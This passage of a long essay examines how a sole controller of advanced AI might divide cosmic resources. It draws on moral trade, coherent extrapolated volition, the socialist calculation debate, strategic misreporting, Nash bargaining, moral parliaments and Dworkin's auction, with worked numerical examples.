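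Another commenter doubted that comfort improves anyone, because moral growth often comes through hardship and unpleasant emotions. A ruler might eventually ask the AI for help in becoming wiser, but might first ask for another change that makes this request impossible. If the two requests are equally likely on any given day, the request for wisdom comes first only half the time, however long the ruler lives. Herd responded that his case does not need anyone's values to change, because most people already wish others more good than ill. He thereby gives up the claim about improvement and relies on generosity that requires little sacrifice, which has its own limits.

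### The kind of person who takes control

Arguments about what most people would do with total power may not apply to those who get it. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, says that the relevant comparison is with the average person who would seize power, and that such people are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). *What is malevolence?* similarly predicts that people in positions of power are substantially more likely than the general population to behave malevolently. Herd also thinks the powerful are worse than average, but only modestly.

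The risk of a malevolent controller can be serious even if malevolent people are rare, because they may be more likely than others to take control. Suppose one person in a hundred is malevolent, and malevolent people are ten times as likely as others to take control. About 9 percent of controllers would then be malevolent, close to the top of Herd's range. The factor of ten is invented, and AI might raise or lower it. A takeover that relied on AI might require less political manoeuvring and more technical foresight than past takeovers did.

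Davidson also argues that people with dark traits often behave badly because it gets them something, and a world leader with amazing technology has less reason to mistreat anyone. But he says that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on how strongly they feel bound to cooperate and to respect law, property and freedom. If so, even a kind usurper would probably have an unusually weak sense that other people are entitled to decide things for themselves. Such a ruler might gladly feed and house everyone but see no reason to give them shares.

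### Other motives for sharing

A controller that doubts its own moral views might hedge by serving several of them. Suppose it has 90 percent confidence in a linear view and 10 percent in a satiable view that a thousandth of all resources would almost completely satisfy. If it scores each view from 0 to 1, giving that thousandth to the satiable view reduces expected value by 0.0009 under the linear view and adds almost 0.1 under the satiable one, more than a hundred times as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought recommend giving a small fraction of resources to easily satisfied views for this sort of reason.

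Demanding views gain much less from hedging. Suppose the controller is 60 percent confident in one linear view and 40 percent in another, and measures both on the same scale. Each unit of resources then does more expected good when spent on the first view, so that view gets everything. The controller could instead split the resources 60–40, in proportion to its confidence, but it would need a reason to adopt that rule. The main weakness of hedging as a motive is that it requires doubt, and people today seldom act as if they knew very little about morality. Hedging also helps only the views that the controller takes seriously, and the controller could serve those views itself without giving anything to the people who hold them.

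Rivals might also agree on shares before anyone knows who will win. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, observes that agents with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Take two equally strong rivals with linear values, and let all the resources be worth 1 to each. Each values a certain half as much as an even chance of getting everything, so they gain from a deal only if fighting wastes resources. If it would destroy a fifth of them, each can expect 0.4 from fighting and 0.5 from an equal split. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, they gain from a deal even when fighting wastes nothing, because half is worth 0.71 and the gamble 0.5.

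The shares in such a deal would roughly follow each side's chance of winning, so a contender with a 10 percent chance might get about a tenth. People with no chance of winning would get nothing unless a contender cared about them or needed their help. This motive could justify very large shares, but only for very few recipients. Its main weakness is that the winner no longer needs the deal after winning, so the deal would hold only if the winner had found a way to bind itself beforehand.

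A controller who wants legitimacy or esteem could give shares to many more people. Herd thinks most people would rather spend eternity as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy. Alexander adds that future historians spread over millions of galaxies may study our generation almost person by person. He cites St. Veronica, whom people still honour for handing Jesus a cloth on his way to the crucifixion.

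Her example also shows how little a controller can give and still be admired. If it owned all of the roughly 10²² stars within reach and divided 10 percent of them equally among ten billion people, each person would get about a hundred billion stars, a galaxy's worth. Most people alive today would be delighted to get just the moon. A controller that wanted gratitude could therefore give only a tiny fraction of the pledge, and would have most reason to be generous to people whose praise it valued. It would have little reason to fund its critics, and it might find it easier to influence how histories describe it than to earn a favorable description.

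Evidential cooperation is the only one of these motives that could lead a controller with linear values to give up nearly everything. The universe may contain a great many agents whom the controller can never affect but who make decisions in a similar way. If the controller treats its own choice as evidence of theirs, then spending on a consensus good suggests that they will do the same, and the controller values all of that spending. Spending on its private projects likewise suggests that the others will spend on theirs, which it doesn't value. Forethought measures the advantage as the ratio of correlated agents who share the controller's consensus values to those who share its private ones.

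Suppose the controller values its own projects five billion times as much as the consensus good, as in Forethought's spending model, and that a trillion similarly wealthy agents elsewhere share its taste for that good but not for its projects. If its choice makes each of them one percentage point more likely to choose the same way, each dollar it spends on the good is evidence that the others will spend about ten billion more. Spending on the good is then worth twice as much to the controller as spending on its own projects. Free-riding wouldn't help, because keeping its money would be evidence that the others are keeping theirs.

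However, all of this spending would go to the consensus good, and the controller need not give anyone a share to direct. If the good is a flourishing civilisation, many people might live happily in it, but the controller would still decide what it was like. The agents elsewhere might include aliens and AIs, so the good they all value might have little to do with what people on Earth want. The main weakness is that this motive applies only to a controller that accepts this way of making decisions and thinks its choices are correlated with those of many others. Forethought's writers disagree about how large the effect would be. If the agents who reason like the controller mostly share its private values, the advantage could largely disappear.

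## Whether a controller could work out the bargain by itself

A controller that wanted the results of moral trade could get them in two ways. It could compute the deal that people with different values would have reached and carry it out, or it could give people shares and let them trade. Under the first method, the controller has Paul give up meat and Victoria give more to the poor, without asking either of them, because it has worked out that they would have agreed to this.

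### The case for computing

A superintelligent adviser could model what each person values and search through far more possible deals than people could. Victoria can't check that Paul would have gone on eating meat without the deal, and a contract can't solve that problem, but an adviser with a good enough model of Paul would know. People who are bad at haggling would also do as well as anyone else. This last advantage may be small, because an AI that could compute the bargain could also help people strike it themselves.

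The best-known proposal for computing what people want is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggested as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that the AI should prevent an AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object to that, but should let people choose their own pizza toppings, because they would still disagree about those.

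A computed bargain could also leave out threats, depending on what the computation assumes will happen if the parties fail to agree. Arbital describes a flaw in assuming that a randomly chosen party becomes dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If everyone else would create heaven, then failure to agree is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to the other 99 percent, slightly less than an empty universe. They would do better to let the 1 percent use all the resources in any way short of hell. The procedure therefore gives the 1 percent the same power as a threat would, even if they never threaten anybody.

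### Starting from one person

A controller might hope to have an AI extrapolate only the controller's own values. In discussions of CEV, some people have argued that if the controller were decent, this would lead to the same result as extrapolating everyone's values. On their view, a decent person who had learned and reflected enough would want other people's wishes to count and would need very little of the universe for selfish purposes. The AI could then consult everyone else on that person's behalf.

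This would lead the person to consult others, but not necessarily to reach the same result as the bargain. To reproduce the bargain, the person would have to give weight to projects they think worthless simply because other people care about them, and many decent people would not do that.

Arbital would leave animals out of the initial extrapolation partly for a similar reason, which is that extrapolated humans would give animals a say if that were right. It acknowledges that this reasoning would equally justify extrapolating only the people who built the AI. Part of its answer is that anyone left out might object or withdraw support, and that "everyone now alive" is a simple rule to agree on. These political reasons would matter little to a controller that nobody can overrule, so it would have to include people because ignoring them is a bad way to treat them.

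It is also uncertain what individual people would come to value. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026) argues that most people, including rulers widely regarded as evil, would want a universe full of flourishing beings if they had nothing to fear and could reflect for long enough. But the comparison is with an empty universe or one run on inhuman values, not with a fair bargain. Habryka still thinks broad representation is important, and says he would prefer an extrapolation of his own values to one of Putin's.

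A reply, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), points out that the result may depend on the order in which someone gains knowledge and control over their own mind. If Hitler learned economics and sociology first, he might discover that Jews had not caused what he blamed them for, but if he gained self-control first, he might make his hatred permanent before he learned anything that could weaken it. The post offers a guess, without data, that between 5 and 50 percent of people would keep hurting others even when completely secure. Several commenters thought this range far too high, but the post's case for extrapolating a group requires only that some individuals' extrapolations turn out badly. In a group, people who care about others would choose well for everyone, and those who don't care might not object as long as the others left them alone.

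### The calculation debate

Economists had a similar argument about whether a socialist state could plan its economy. In the 1930s Oskar Lange proposed that planners find the right prices by trial and error. They would start with any set of prices, raise the price of whatever ran short, lower the price of whatever piled up, and repeat until supply matched demand.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that this kind of theory assumes a single mind knows all the facts and everyone's preferences. Finding the best use of resources would then be a matter of logic. The hard part is that this knowledge is scattered among people who each know a little, such as the shipper who makes a living from half-empty voyages of tramp steamers. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, though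 hardly any of them know whether a source of supply has failed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek and Lionel Robbins had claimed that nobody could in practice solve the equations, because there were too many. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that his answer would now be "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve them in less than a second. He described the market as a calculating device from before the electronic age. This answers the earlier claim, but not the objection in Hayek's 1945 essay that the difficulty is getting the right numbers to put into the equations.

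Very capable AI would weaken some parts of Hayek's argument more than others. Solving the equations would be less of an obstacle, although an economy full of AI systems would be much more complicated than the one Lange had in mind. Local knowledge would matter less too, because sensors and AI agents could notice an idle machine or a half-empty ship. News from distant galaxies would take millions of years to arrive, so someone there would have to make decisions, but that could be a copy of the controller's own AI. Hayek's point about time and place supports having local decision-makers, but it gives no reason for them to have values of their own.

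Hayek's point about ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know" still applies. A planner of food supplies can see what people buy, but hardly anyone has had to choose between a nature preserve and a civilisation in a distant galaxy, so there is very little behaviour from which to infer people's preferences. The controller would have to ask them, or find some way to look inside their minds.

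### Why people would misreport their values

People have a reason to answer falsely when they know their answers will decide who gets what. Suppose a controller has two galaxies, one near and one far, and asks Ada and Ben to divide 100 points between them. It will give each galaxy to whoever assigns it more points. Ada truly values the near galaxy at 60 and the far one at 40, while Ben values them at 90 and 10. If both are honest, Ben gets the near galaxy and Ada gets the far one, for a total true value of 130. But if Ada claims 95 and 5, she gets the near galaxy, which is worth 60 to her, and Ben gets the far one, which is worth 10 to him. Ada gains 20 points, but the total falls to 70.

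A better-designed rule might prevent this particular lie, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that the problem is very general. The theorem concerns rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and choose a single winner. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they like better by reporting a false ranking, whatever the others report. It is unanimous if an option that everyone ranks first always wins, and dictatorial if the same person's first choice always wins. *Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power* (Bonifacio, 2023) states the theorem this way: when there are more than two options and people may have any preferences, a rule is unanimous and strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial.

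Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, notes that the theorem fails when there are only two options, since an ordinary majority vote then gives nobody a reason to lie, and that it does not cover rules that use chance. For example, a controller could draw one person's name at random and carry out that person's first choice. Everyone would then answer honestly, but there would be no compromise. Some other rules also give nobody a reason to lie if people's preferences are restricted in certain ways. Moral views are hard to restrict like this, because people often care about what everyone else does with their resources.

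When people own resources, some lies leave the liar worse off. Suppose Ada and Ben each start with half of the near galaxy and half of the far one, and each values their own holdings at 50 points. If Ada gave Ben half of her part of the near galaxy for all of his part of the far one, she would have 55 points and Ben would have 67.5. If she pretended to care almost only about the near galaxy and acted accordingly, she would have to refuse the trade and would stay at 50. She could still bluff a little to get better terms, so trade does not make people honest either, but with many traders, Ben could take his offer to someone else.

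An AI that could read values directly from people's brains would not need to ask about them. It might do very well the first time, if nobody expected it. But if people expected another reading, they would have a reason to change their values beforehand. Ada, for example, could cultivate an obsession with the near galaxy, or bring up her children to have one.

### Values that do not exist yet

Even a perfect reading of people's values would find only the ones they have now. Lange remarked that the television industry created the demand for television sets. He took this as a reason for planners to decide on long-term investments, since current prices contain no information about future wants. But current preferences contain very little of that information either. People may come to care deeply about kinds of music, worship or friendship that nobody has invented yet, perhaps only after living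 with them or arguing about them for years.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He wrote that an AI should not extrapolate the person you would become if you decided everything alone "in a padded cell", so it would have to model how people influence each other. He also thought that when predictions of someone's wishes diverge widely, which he calls spread, the AI should keep options open and wait for people to decide. He guessed that people would want CEV to give civilisation emergency help rather than decide its future.

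More computing power would not remove all of the spread. One commenter on the 2026 post gives the example of someone who dislikes beer. If they keep drinking it, they may come to enjoy it and be glad they did, but if they never start, they will not miss it. Both outcomes are stable, and the person's present tastes don't determine which is right, so a controller that computes the answer has to pick one of the two histories for them.

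The controller is also limited in how closely it can model people, because a simulation detailed enough to show what someone would come to value after decades of experience might itself be a person. Yudkowsky thought that ruling out conscious simulations might limit how accurately an AI could predict individuals, though it might still predict populations. For example, it might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree with some proposal. That would be accurate enough for choosing a consensus good, but useless for finding people with very rare values, such as Forethought's bodhisattvas (one in 10,000 people), because the two-percentage-point margin of error is 200 times the size of the group. If the controller allowed conscious simulations, it would no longer be working out the bargain by itself, because the simulated people would be taking part and might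 reasonably expect a share of the gains.

### Critics, champions and superreflectors

Other people also affect how well a controller reflects on its own values. Forethought warns that someone who takes power alone may be surrounded only by yes-men who depend on the ruler and won't argue hard for different values. Several powerholders with different ideologies could challenge one another, and Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing their number from one to between ten and a hundred. The benefit would probably be small if they all belonged to the same faction, and they would need to spend time together rather than retreat to friends and flattering AIs.

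A controller could tell an AI to criticise it, but it could also switch the AI off when the criticism hurt. Giving people shares helps only if they can keep them after an argument. People who depend on a ruler's goodwill may not push unwelcome values very hard, as Forethought says of those without power, and the same would be true of recipients who feared losing their shares. (Whether such dependence is also wrong in itself is a separate matter.)

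A larger group of powerholders might include champions for rare values, who could use AI labour to develop the best version of an unusual moral view and then try to persuade the others. This would be valuable if the view contained something everyone else had missed, such as a kind of moral good unrelated to consciousness. Forethought thinks a group of about ten thousand powerholders would get most of this benefit, though it is very unsure how common champions are.

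It sets the limit there because of the superreflectors, whose AIs would search every value system they could find or invent. It argues that a single superreflector would supply everything the champions could and more. If one person in ten were a superreflector, a group of ten randomly chosen powerholders would have about a 65 percent chance of including one. At a rate of one in 10,000, the group would need ten thousand powerholders for about a 63 percent chance.

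A controller that was a superreflector could therefore do this search alone. But it would also be the only judge of the results, so if it rejected the most important insight, nobody would act on that insight. With many powerholders, the few who accepted an insight could still put their resources behind it, even if most of the others rejected it.

### Which gains need real holders

Computing the bargain works best for what people already want and have no reason to hide. A controller could choose widely shared consensus goods, provide for people with modest wants, and look for hybrid goods that combine known values. Computation works much less well for rare values, values people have yet to form, and anything that depends on criticism the controller would prefer not to hear. The gains from trade between linear values are partly among these harder cases, because small errors about what people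 want could misdirect the resources of whole galaxies.

The controller could also combine the two methods by computing deals and letting people refuse them. Its AI could suggest the swap to Ada and Ben, and if Ada said no, the controller would learn that the AI had probably misjudged her or offered too little. Lange accepted something like this for consumer goods, where he expected computers to make forecasts that the market would later have to confirm. But Ada has a real choice only if she keeps something when she refuses, so she needs her share before the AI makes its first offer.

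## Rules for deciding who gets a share and how large

Before anyone can refuse an offer, the controller has to decide who starts with what. To compare the main rules, suppose there are 100 galaxies and 100 people. Ninety people hold view A, which one galaxy in total would fully satisfy. Nine people hold view B and one holds view C. Both B and C are linear, meaning each extra galaxy adds as much value as the last, and neither values what the other would do with a galaxy.

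The simplest rule gives each person one galaxy. A's followers then hold 90 galaxies and have no use for 89 of them. The controller could also give shares to groups in proportion to their number of adherents. The totals would be the same, but each group would own its share collectively. A's followers could then give away their spare galaxies in a single decision, but anyone who left the group would lose their share. Equal shares per view would help C greatly, although A's followers would still hold about 32 galaxies they don't need. Alternatively, the controller could satisfy A first and divide the other 99 galaxies between the two remaining views, either equally or by number of adherents.

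The last column below gives the fraction of all possible value the controller could expect if B and C each have a 50% chance of being the correct view and nobody trades afterwards.

| Rule | A | B | C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person | 90 | 9 | 1 | 5% |
| Equal shares per view | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3% |
| A first, the rest by adherents | 1 | 89.1 | 9.9 | 49.5% |
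| A first, the rest by view | 1 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from using A's surplus, which leaves A's followers no worse off. How B and C split the other 99 galaxies makes no difference to the expected value, but it matters a great deal to B and C. To choose between the last two rows, the controller must judge whether nine people should count for nine times as much as one, or whether a view deserves an equal chance however few people hold it.

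Satisfying modest views first works here because there is only one modest view. If 200 such views each needed a galaxy, they would use up everything before B and C got anything, and the controller would need another rule to choose among them.

### Nash bargaining

The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the no-deal point (the default in Ord's account of moral trade). Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the numbers of galaxies that go to each view, and suppose that without a deal nobody gets anything. The product is then

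min(a, 1) × b × c, where a + b + c = 100

A's gain stops growing at one galaxy, so giving the other 99 to B and C increases the product more. Because *b* × *c* is largest when the two are equal, the solution is 1, 49.5 and 49.5. Raising each group's gain to the power of its number of members changes the solution to 1, 89.1 and 9.9. The formula therefore produces both versions of "A first" without anyone having to label A as satiable.

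Multiplying the parties' gains also avoids comparing how much followers of different views care. If A's followers multiplied all their numbers by a thousand, every product would grow a thousandfold and the same outcome would win. And because the product is zero if any party gains nothing, this method never leaves a party with nothing when a deal could help everyone. Adding up the gains of B and C, by contrast, would give no reason to prefer an even split to giving B everything.

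However, the no-deal point can change the result a lot. If each person would keep one galaxy without a deal, A's followers have nothing to gain, and B and C bargain over the 89 spare galaxies. Each gains 44.5, so B ends up with 53.5 and C with 45.5. If, without a deal, B would instead seize half the galaxies and leave the others with nothing, an equally weighted bargain gives B 74.5 and C 24.5.

*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) applies the Nash bargaining solution to a single person torn between moral theories. This case has no natural default, so somebody has to choose what happens if no deal is reached. A controller would make that choice for the recipients, and so decide how strong each one's bargaining position is.

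### When people bargain

When people bargain also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought point out that if people bargained today, many might get most of what they want from a few goods. Once rich, they would already have those goods and would have only their open-ended wants left to bargain over.

In the example, suppose A's followers value each extra galaxy a thousandth as much as the first. If everyone bargains over all 100 galaxies at once, starting from nothing, A still ends up with one. But if the controller gives A its galaxy immediately and leaves the other 99 for a later bargain, A's followers can gain only extra galaxies from that bargain, and how little they value these doesn't affect the formula's result. The three views split the 99 galaxies equally, and A ends up with 34. If the bargain is weighted by number of members, A ends up with 90.1 and C with slightly less than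 one.

A controller could easily cause this by accident, because it seems humane to meet everyone's needs now and leave the distant galaxies until later. Waiting also keeps options open, which is why Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. The controller could wait without favouring A if it treated the first galaxy as part of the later bargain and measured everyone's gains from the original starting point. But it would have to announce this early, or A's followers could reasonably say that the galaxy was already theirs.

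### A moral parliament

A moral parliament is a method for making decisions under moral uncertainty. Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2006, and Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each moral view gets imaginary delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in it. The delegates make deals and then vote. Newberry and Ord favour "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 9 percent of the votes has a 9 percent chance of winning.

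Suppose A has 90 delegates, B has nine and C has one. Under ordinary majority voting, A's delegates could decide everything. Under proportional chances voting without a deal, B or C would win one time in ten and take all 100 galaxies, including A's. A's delegates therefore have a reason to negotiate even with C's single delegate. Everyone does better by agreeing to guarantee A its galaxy and put the other 99 to use, but Newberry and Ord give no formula for dividing those 99 between B and C.

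If the delegates failed to agree, a real lottery could give everything to a view with one vote in a hundred. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain as if a lottery will follow, and then choosing the option with the most votes. A controller could use this method only with delegates it had simulated, because real representatives would eventually notice that there was never a lottery. A's representatives would then have no reason to make concessions.

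The controller would also have to decide what the delegates represent. If they represent its own confidence in each moral view, and it is 90 percent sure of view C, then C gets 90 percent of the delegates even though 99 out of 100 people reject it. If they represent each view's adherents, the parliament reflects what people believe but no longer addresses the controller's own moral doubts.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant use a bargaining approach to defend a simpler rule for charitable giving, that of splitting the money in proportion to one's confidence in each view. This would give the controller torn 60–40 between two linear views a reason to divide resources 60–40, without comparing how much is at stake on each.

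Parliaments can also produce inconsistent decisions. Suppose three equal blocs vote on plans A, B and C, and two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament votes on two plans at a time, whoever sets the order can make any of the three win. Deciding everything in one enormous vote removes the problem, but Newberry and Ord consider such a decision too complex to be practical. A superintelligent AI might manage it. Newberry and Ord also think that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

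### A minimum for everyone

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that everyone exposed to the risk of AI development should receive some of the benefit. For example, a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would still bear part of the risk, so they think fairness requires that she get part of the benefit. They also want to avoid unnecessarily large changes in who holds wealth and power. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever their politics, and do not propose an exact formula for dividing the benefits.

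Their other proposal is "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. It holds that society should satisfy a value if doing so would take only a tiny fraction of resources and people object only because of the cost. They imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of its output would provide every person with $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare, which they calculate would require 50 to 75 times the world output of 2017. Whether an extremely rich giver gave anything would matter far more than whether it gave 0.1 percent or 10 percent, because even a very small share could do so much good.

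Bostrom and colleagues note that a single extremely powerful actor could bring this about if it were generous enough. But a controller could give A's followers their galaxy, provide the other ten people with a comfortable income, and keep nearly all of the other 99 galaxies for itself. Epsilon-magnanimity sets only a minimum, which would give B and C very little of what they want.

Another recommendation is a kind of insurance that people would agree to before anyone knows who will gain from superintelligence. Like a deal between rivals, it would give a controller no reason to share once it had won.

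### Who counts, and who can multiply

Exposure to risk is a fairly simple test for deciding who gets a share, and children alive at the time would clearly pass it. But somebody would have to manage their shares, and if parents did, large families would direct more resources than small ones. People born later would have to rely on gifts and inheritance unless the controller reserved some galaxies for them. Animals can benefit from resources without being able to direct them, so a guardian chosen by the controller would have to decide what was good for them. Bostrom and colleagues would help animals, including wild ones, as part of epsilon-magnanimity, which doesn't require giving animals shares.

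Digital minds are harder to handle because people could make any number of them and design their preferences. Suppose C's one follower makes 99 digital copies of themselves. There are now 199 people, and equal shares per person give C's side about 50 galaxies instead of one. B's followers then have a strong reason to copy themselves too.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the same problem for voting. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let people buy political power by paying for copies. One solution they mention is to split a person's voting rights between that person and anyone they create, so that each "clan" keeps the same total. If the controller split shares this way, C's follower and the 99 copies would have a hundredth of a galaxy each. The rule would remove the incentive to make copies to gain shares, but children with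 many siblings would start with less, and so would a digital mind, even one that disagreed with its maker about everything.

A view's followers can exploit equal shares per view by splitting into several views, without creating more people. If B's followers split into two churches over a minor point, there are four views with 25 galaxies each, and B's followers hold 50. If each of the nine founds a church, they hold about 82. If everyone has a separate creed, the rule gives the same result as equal shares per person. The controller could try to judge when two creeds are really one, but it could also use that power to merge views it disliked. Rules that count people or delegates don't have this problem. As Newberry and Ord note, it makes no difference to their parliament whether 90 delegates represent one theory or ten versions of it that agree on the choice at hand. But counting adherents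 rewards recruitment, so the controller might have to count them on a single date that nobody knew beforehand.

### Views that want others to have nothing

Some people care less about having galaxies than about what others have. Suppose B's followers hate C and consider each galaxy C holds as bad as losing two of their own. If the three views start from nothing and have equal weight, B's gain in the Nash formula is b − 2c. The solution gives B 82.5 galaxies and C 16.5, whereas each would get 49.5 without the hatred. B therefore gets more galaxies if its followers hate C, or if they convince the controller that they do.

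Epsilon-magnanimity has a similar weakness. It covers values that people oppose only because satisfying them takes resources, so a hostile group might disqualify a harmless view that requires few resources by objecting to it on other grounds.

A rule that ignored all preferences about what other people do with their shares would exclude some that most people would think deserve weight, such as the preference of someone who cannot bear the thought of animals being tortured in a distant galaxy. The controller would therefore have to distinguish moral objections from hatred, which would be hard because B's followers would no doubt say that their objection to C was moral.

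### Persons or groups

Many things people value, such as a language or a form of worship, need a community. Agreements over AI may also be between governments. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a plan with nine founding countries, in which voting power depends on each country's equity and the United States has 52 percent of the votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Such shares reflect what states can contribute, which may have little to do with their populations.

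Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a proposal for a deal between all major world powers, including a verified slowdown of AI development by the United States and China. The proposal raised a worry that if such a deal also gave governments parts of space to use as they pleased, a dictator's territory might eventually contain far more people than have ever lived, none of whom had agreed to the deal. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the resources within reach could support about 10³⁵ human lives, so even a thousandth of those resources would give an autocracy 10³² future subjects. These people might have no say in how they were governed, even if their lives were pleasant.

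If shares went to individuals, the autocracy's citizens would have claims of their own. Most people seem to want at least this much power. Bostrom and colleagues think that most would much rather have certain control of their own lives than a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. But a ruler could order citizens to hand over their shares, or use an AI so persuasive that they gave them up willingly. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that, in a world with such AI, consent might count only if the person had access to a qualified AI adviser. The controller would then have to ensure that everyone in the autocracy had one, which the ruler would probably resent.

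One compromise would give shares to individuals and let them pool their shares in groups, provided members could leave and take their part with them. This would protect the first members, but people born later might have no part to take. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a different protection, in which every probe leaving the solar system carries an AI that enforces a universal code. The code would forbid seizing other people's resources, causing astronomical suffering and endangering the universe, but would otherwise let communities govern themselves. An autocracy could therefore comply without holding elections. A stricter code could require them, but Forethought warns that a code that is too broad and too hard to change might prevent moral progress.

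### Letting people choose the rule

Letting people vote on the rule would not spare a controller these judgements, because it would have to decide who could vote and how to count the votes. A's followers get the galaxy they need under all four rules in the table, so suppose they abstain. B's followers do best if the controller satisfies A first and divides the rest by adherents, while C's follower does best if it divides the rest by view. B's side wins by nine votes to one if the controller counts people, but the result is a tie if it counts views. If A's followers want more galaxies even slightly, they can vote for equal shares per person and win easily. Holding an earlier vote on how to count the votes would raise the same questions.

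Asking people would still be useful. If one galaxy really does satisfy A's followers, everyone could accept dropping two of the four rules. B and C both do better under any of the other three rules than under equal shares per person without trade, and both do better with 49.5 galaxies than with 33.3. That leaves only the two versions of "A first", and B and C prefer different ones. The controller could draw lots between them but would still have to choose the odds.

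## Dividing resources and letting people exchange them

Once people hold shares, the controller might step back and let them trade. The second welfare theorem in economics seems to support this approach. Under certain conditions, a society can reach any efficient (Pareto optimal) outcome by choosing what people start with and then letting them trade in competitive markets.

*The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* (Hammond, 1997) sets out the conditions. Everything people want must have a market, and no trader can be large enough to move prices. The starting transfers must be lump sums, which do not depend on anything the recipients do. People must like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either bundle alone, and there must always be some small change they would welcome. Production must not have economies of scale. Wealth must not be so concentrated that its owners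 would gain nothing by taking everything everyone else owns.

In principle, a controller could use the theorem to reach an outcome it had chosen by handing out the right holdings and letting people trade. Governments find lump-sum transfers difficult because most taxes change how people behave, but a controller that owns everything can simply give things away. However, the theorem gives no basis for choosing among efficient outcomes, and Hammond points out that an arrangement in which a dictator leaves slaves just enough to stay alive can be efficient. To reach a particular outcome, the controller would also have to know what everyone wants, which trade was supposed to make unnecessary.

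A more modest plan is for the controller to choose a fair starting point and accept whatever outcome trade produced. The first welfare theorem supports this plan. It shows that competitive markets lead to some efficient outcome wherever people start, and it needs much weaker assumptions than the second welfare theorem.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described such a starting point in 1981. Shipwrecked people reach an uninhabited island where nobody has a prior claim to anything. They each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on the island, and an auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells. The result passes what Dworkin called the envy test, which means that nobody prefers another person's purchases to their own, since anyone could have bought the same things. Identical bundles would pass it too, but they could still be unfair. If someone swapped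 all the island's goods for plovers' eggs and claret and divided those equally, anyone who hated both would do badly.

### A settler and a hedonist

Suppose a settler cares only about space near the Earth, which makes up 1 percent of all resources, while a hedonist values all resources equally. Each starts with half of everything. Without trade, each gets 50 percent of what they value. If the settler exchanges all their distant space for the hedonist's half of nearby space, the settler ends up with 100 percent of what they value and the hedonist with 99 percent.

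In this deal the settler gives up 49.5 percent of all resources for 0.5 percent, so each unit of nearby space trades for 99 units of distant space. A market would set the same exchange rate, because the settler has no other use for distant space. In a private negotiation, the hedonist might have accepted anything above 0.5 percent and ended up with little more than half of what they wanted.

Dworkin's auction also gives this result. If the settler and the hedonist have 100 tokens each, the settler spends them all on nearby space and the hedonist spends them all on the rest.

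The auction does better than an equal division when someone wants less than an equal share. Suppose the settler wants only half of nearby space. If they already own half of everything, the hedonist has nothing to offer them, so 49.5 percent of all resources may go unused. In an auction, the settler would buy what they wanted and stop, and the hedonist would buy everything else with their tokens.

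The same thing happens with the 100 galaxies and three views. If each person gets equal tokens, the 90 followers of view A buy the one galaxy they want. The nine followers of B and the one follower of C then divide the rest in proportion to their tokens, so B gets 89.1 galaxies and C gets 9.9. This gives the same division as satisfying A first and dividing the rest by number of adherents, but the controller doesn't need to know which view is easily satisfied. The result is fragile, because if A's followers want extra galaxies even slightly, they will spend all their tokens and end up with 90.

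### Caring what others do with their shares

So far the settler and the hedonist have cared only about what they get themselves, but people with moral views usually also care about what others do. Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* contrasts moral views with a taste for berries. Someone who likes raspberries benefits when other people prefer blueberries, because they can swap. A vegetarian may gain from a deal with a meat-eater, but would rather the meat-eater were a vegetarian too. So whatever people do with their shares may affect others who have no part in the transaction, an effect economists call an externality.

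Suppose the hedonist wants to fill distant space with minds in undifferentiated bliss, which appalls the settler. The settler values owning all of nearby space at 100 points and loses 2 points for each percent of all resources that the hedonist fills in distant space. The settler would now gain 50 points from the full trade and lose 99. They would still make a smaller trade, in which they give up less than 25 percent of all resources and leave the rest of their distant space empty.

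Suppose 1,000 settlers and 1,000 hedonists divide the same resources. A full portion of nearby space is worth 100 points to each settler, and each again loses 2 points for every percent that hedonists fill. A settler who sells their distant space gains 50 points and loses only about 0.1, because one sale adds so little to the percentage that hedonists fill. So all the settlers sell, and each ends up 49 points worse off than if none had traded.

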